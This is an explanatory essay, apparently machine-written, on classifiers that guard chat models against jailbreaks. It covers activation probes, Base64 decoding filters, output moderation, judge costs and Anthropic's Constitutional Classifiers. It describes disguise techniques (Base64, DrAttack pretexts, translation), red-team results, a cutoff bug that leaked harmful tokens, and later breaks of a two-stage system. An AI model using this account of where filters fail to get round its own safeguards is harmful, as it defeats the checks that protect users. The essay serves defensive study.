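Suppose the cookery school trains a classifier on 1,000 plays in which a student asks for the secret dessert, and on no other plays. A classifier that flags every play gets all of these examples right. If the school adds 1,000 plays about egg whites and oven temperatures, the same shortcut gets half of the plays wrong, so the classifier has to learn to tell them apart by the request inside.

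In *WildTeaming at Scale*, a chat model trained only on harmful examples refused more than half of the harmless disguised prompts.

The closest evidence for classifiers comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Sharma, Tong and colleagues varied both harmful and harmless training examples by methods such as translation, paraphrasing and known jailbreak techniques. Using more of these methods generally made the classifiers more robust.

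Robustness fell when the researchers left out their list of harmless subjects, even though that list contains no attacks. This is probably because a classifier prone to false alarms needs a higher threshold to stay within the same false positive rate, and it then misses more harmful content.

Sharma and colleagues recommend checking that each machine-written attack gets a harmful answer from a model without safety training, because training on low-quality attacks may make the classifier worse.

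### Reading the host model's activations

Legilimens avoids most of the cost of a separate classifier by reusing work that the host model has already done. For input moderation, it works as follows:

1. The host model passes the prompt through a stack of processing blocks (32 of them in Llama 2).
2. To choose the first token of its reply, the model computes a list of numbers that can draw on every word of the prompt.
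3. Legilimens copies this list from the last block. In Llama 2, it contains 4,096 numbers.
4. A small network with three layers turns the numbers into a verdict of safe or unsafe.

For output and combined moderation, Legilimens copies the numbers that the host model computes when it produces the last token, a marker that ends the reply. By then, they can draw on both the prompt and the reply. If H is the host model's computation and C is the small network, then

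verdict = C(H(text))

Training changes only C, so the host model's answers stay the same.

The list is the same length for a ten-word prompt as for a thousand-word one, so the small network's work doesn't grow with the text. Wu and colleagues measured 0.003 milliseconds per query for Legilimens, compared with 30 milliseconds for BeaverDam-7B and 431 for Llama Guard 2. The Legilimens figure excludes the host model's computation, which the service has to run anyway.

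It also leaves out the delay caused by the host model having to finish a reply before Legilimens can classify it. A service that normally displays replies word by word would have to hold each one back until it has been classified, or risk showing harmful text.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this delay with a probe that produces a score after every token. Training it is difficult because each label describes a whole exchange, and two exchanges can begin with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns harmful. If every token has equal weight in training, the probe learns to score the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful.

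To fix this, the researchers average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens and then weight each position by that average. If z(t) is the average at token t, then

weight(t) = exp(z(t)) / sum of exp(z(s)) over all positions s

Positions with high scores dominate the total. Treating an innocent opening as innocent therefore incurs almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange incurs a heavy one. Averaging also prevents one odd token from triggering a flag.

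A probe of this kind on Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, by their estimate. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues got their best results by reading all the host model's layers, while Wu and colleagues found that reading nine blocks instead of one changed Legilimens's accuracy in combined moderation by at most 0.4 points. This may be because the tests differed in difficulty. Legilimens already scored close to perfect on its combined test, whereas Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to break the safeguards.

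Both methods require access to the host model's activations, and the operator needs to retrain the probe after changing the host, because the same position in the list can represent something different in another model. Retraining takes little compute, at least for Legilimens, which Wu and colleagues trained on a single consumer graphics card. Trained on 100 examples, it was 86.5% to 97.3% accurate in combined moderation, depending on the host.

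Probes can cause false alarms that are easy to overlook. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged more harmless scientific requests than a separate classifier did, even though the researchers had set both to the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations.

### Decoding text before classifying it

A program can also remove a disguise before the classifier receives the text. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a small local filter that decodes any Base64 in a prompt and marks the result as decoded. A compact language model then turns the text into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a small classifier converts these into a probability of harm. The filter blocks the prompt if the probability is at least 0.25.

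Decoding made a very large difference. The filter caught all 100 harmful Base64 prompts with this step and 7% without it.

In principle, decoding also helps innocent users. If a student encodes a question about egg whites, the classifier can judge the question instead of treating the code as suspicious. Ahmed and colleagues didn't test this, because none of their harmless prompts were encoded.

A decoder works only on the formats it was built for, and it has to detect them reliably. The published rule matches any four consecutive characters that are valid in Base64, which would include the word "cake". A working version would need a stricter test, such as whether the decoded text is readable. A language model could decode more formats, but it would be slower.

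The filter caught none of 60 prompts from DrAttack, which contain no code to decode, at its default threshold of 0.25, but it caught all of them at 0.03. Ahmed and colleagues suggest using the lower threshold whenever a prompt has features typical of this attack, such as a research or educational pretext.

Their figures don't fully support this advice. They report that most DrAttack prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, but a threshold of 0.03 would have missed all of these prompts. Their other results suggest the scores were between 0.03 and 0.07, which would fit the reported average of 0.05.

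It is also unclear how many false alarms the lower threshold would cause. According to the paper, it would cause none, because none of the 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027. Yet the same classifier had a precision of 95.2% at 0.25, so some harmless prompts must have scored at least that high. Unless these results come from different sets of prompts, they can't both be right. Genuine researchers and teachers would also face the lower threshold most often, and the test included no group of harmless prompts worded like theirs.

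The decoding step takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, but the whole filter takes longer. The advertised time of 37.6 milliseconds and the advertised detection rate of 95.9% come from different classifiers. The version with the 95.9% detection rate averaged 70 milliseconds in the full timing test, and the slowest 1% of prompts took more than 460 milliseconds. This is still fast enough for most chat services.

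### Checking the reply

A useful answer has to contain the name of the dessert in some form, however a student disguises the question. Output moderation uses this by checking the reply, and some classifiers detect harm much better in replies than in prompts. In the comparison by Waibl and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 64.6% of plain harmful prompts but 92.1% of harmful replies. Llama Guard 4 flagged 70.4% of the prompts and 82.3% of the replies.

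The replies answered undisguised versions of nearly the same requests, so these results don't show how well the systems would handle a reply written as a scene from a play. Checking replies also produced more false positives in one system, Ministral 3B, which flagged 6.9% of harmless replies, compared with 1.7% of harmless prompts.

Sharma and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They took a random sample of prompts that people had written to attack their system and measured how many got a harmful answer with different safeguards in place:

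| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| Trained refusals only | 14% |
| Trained refusals and an input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusals, an input classifier and an output classifier | 0.5% |

The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the other two safeguards. All these rates are low partly because attackers often changed the meaning of their questions to avoid the filters, so the answers didn't count as harmful.

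Output classifiers may also work better against unfamiliar disguises. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, they did better on attacks with new disguises than on attacks with familiar ones. The researchers suggest two reasons. A disguise that was new to the input classifier didn't necessarily produce a reply that was new to the output classifier. Some of the new disguises also made the host model's answers worse, and these strange answers may have looked more suspicious.

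The main risk is that the output classifier acts too late. Sharma and colleagues tested this on about 10,000 replies to attacks. They took the replies that only the output classifier had blocked and cut each one off where that classifier would have stopped it. Of these shortened replies, 117 already contained harmful information. Bugs in the surrounding software can also delay the cutoff. During their public test, one bug let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply, and one report at first looked like a complete break of the system.

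Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier makes disguised answers easier to detect by checking the reply together with the prompt. Their first version increased the compute used for classification by about 50%, because a larger model had to process every reply.

### Paying for a general-purpose judge

General-purpose judges were better than dedicated detectors at separating harmful from harmless requests in the same disguise, but they take longer and often cost more. The table gives averages from Waibl and colleagues' jailbreak and prompt-injection tests, which processed one prompt at a time.

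| System | Type | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ministral 3B | Judge | 0.44 | $0.04 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Judge | 0.66 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | Judge | 0.94 | $0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | Judge | 0.95 | $0.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | Judge | 1.25 | $1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Judge | 2.03 | $1.25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Judge | 2.46 | $0.14 |
| Lakera Guard | Dedicated detector | 0.21 | Free tier |
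| PIGuard | Dedicated detector | 0.21 | $0.07 |

At these prices, checking a million prompts would cost about $940 with GPT-5.4 and $105 with GPT-5 mini. Either cost would be trivial for a small cookery school, where the extra second would probably matter more. The difference would be very large for a service that handles hundreds of millions of messages a day.

Some judges also slow down on disguised prompts. The larger gpt-oss model took 0.72 seconds on plain prompts, less than a third of its average here. An operator who measures delay only on ordinary traffic could underestimate the delay during an attack.

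The cost of running a guard model depends heavily on whether it processes prompts in batches. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B cost 12.9 cents per thousand plain prompts when it processed them one at a time and 0.4 cents when it processed many together. A busy service can fill batches easily, but a quiet one would have to make users wait or pay for idle hardware.

Waibl and colleagues timed remote services from a single machine in the United States and left network time out of the figures for local systems. The differences in speed between judges and local detectors are therefore approximate.

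### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic combines several of these remedies in its *Constitutional Classifiers*. The "constitution" is a written list of what the classifiers should block and allow. At the cookery school, it might forbid naming the competition dessert but allow inventing a dessert for a birthday. A language model writes prompts and replies for each entry, other programs disguise some of them, and the classifiers learn from the results. To change the policy, the operator edits the list and generates new training data.

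Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a single method that could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimated that about 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

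However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product.

The researchers then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and a much longer list of harmless subjects. In automated tests with disguises kept out of training, the protected model refused more than 95% of attacks, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in their sample of 5,000, and the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

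These results come from two different systems. The first withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but blocked far too much. The second was practical but was tested only against automated attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost in 2026 by using classifiers in stages. A cheap classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and e is the share of traffic that the first passes on, then

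average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

In their first two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and sent about 10% of exchanges to it, so checking an exchange took, on average, about 43% as much compute as running the second classifier every time. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers a second check. But the second stage never checks a harmful exchange that the first stage misses.

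The final system uses a probe as the first stage. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Two ordinary classifiers agreed more often, so combining them helped less.

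The table compares the four systems the researchers tested. A serious break is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious breaks found | Attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
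| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the older classifiers' cost, not the host model's. If the older classifiers added about 24% to the cost of running the host model, as Sharma and colleagues estimated for their version, the new system would add less than 1%.

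The savings are much better established than the gain in robustness. At the rate for the two-stage system without a probe, we would expect 1.7 serious breaks in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is no evidence that the probe made the system harder to break. Even at the oldest system's rate, we would expect only 3.7, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different host models, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

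The final system faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and nobody found a method that answered all eight questions in enough detail. Nobody found one for the earlier two-stage system during its reward programme either, but experts outside the programme later broke it with considerable effort and automated tools.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect such failures. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) indicates that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a filter much weaker than the model it protects can't catch every disguised prompt.
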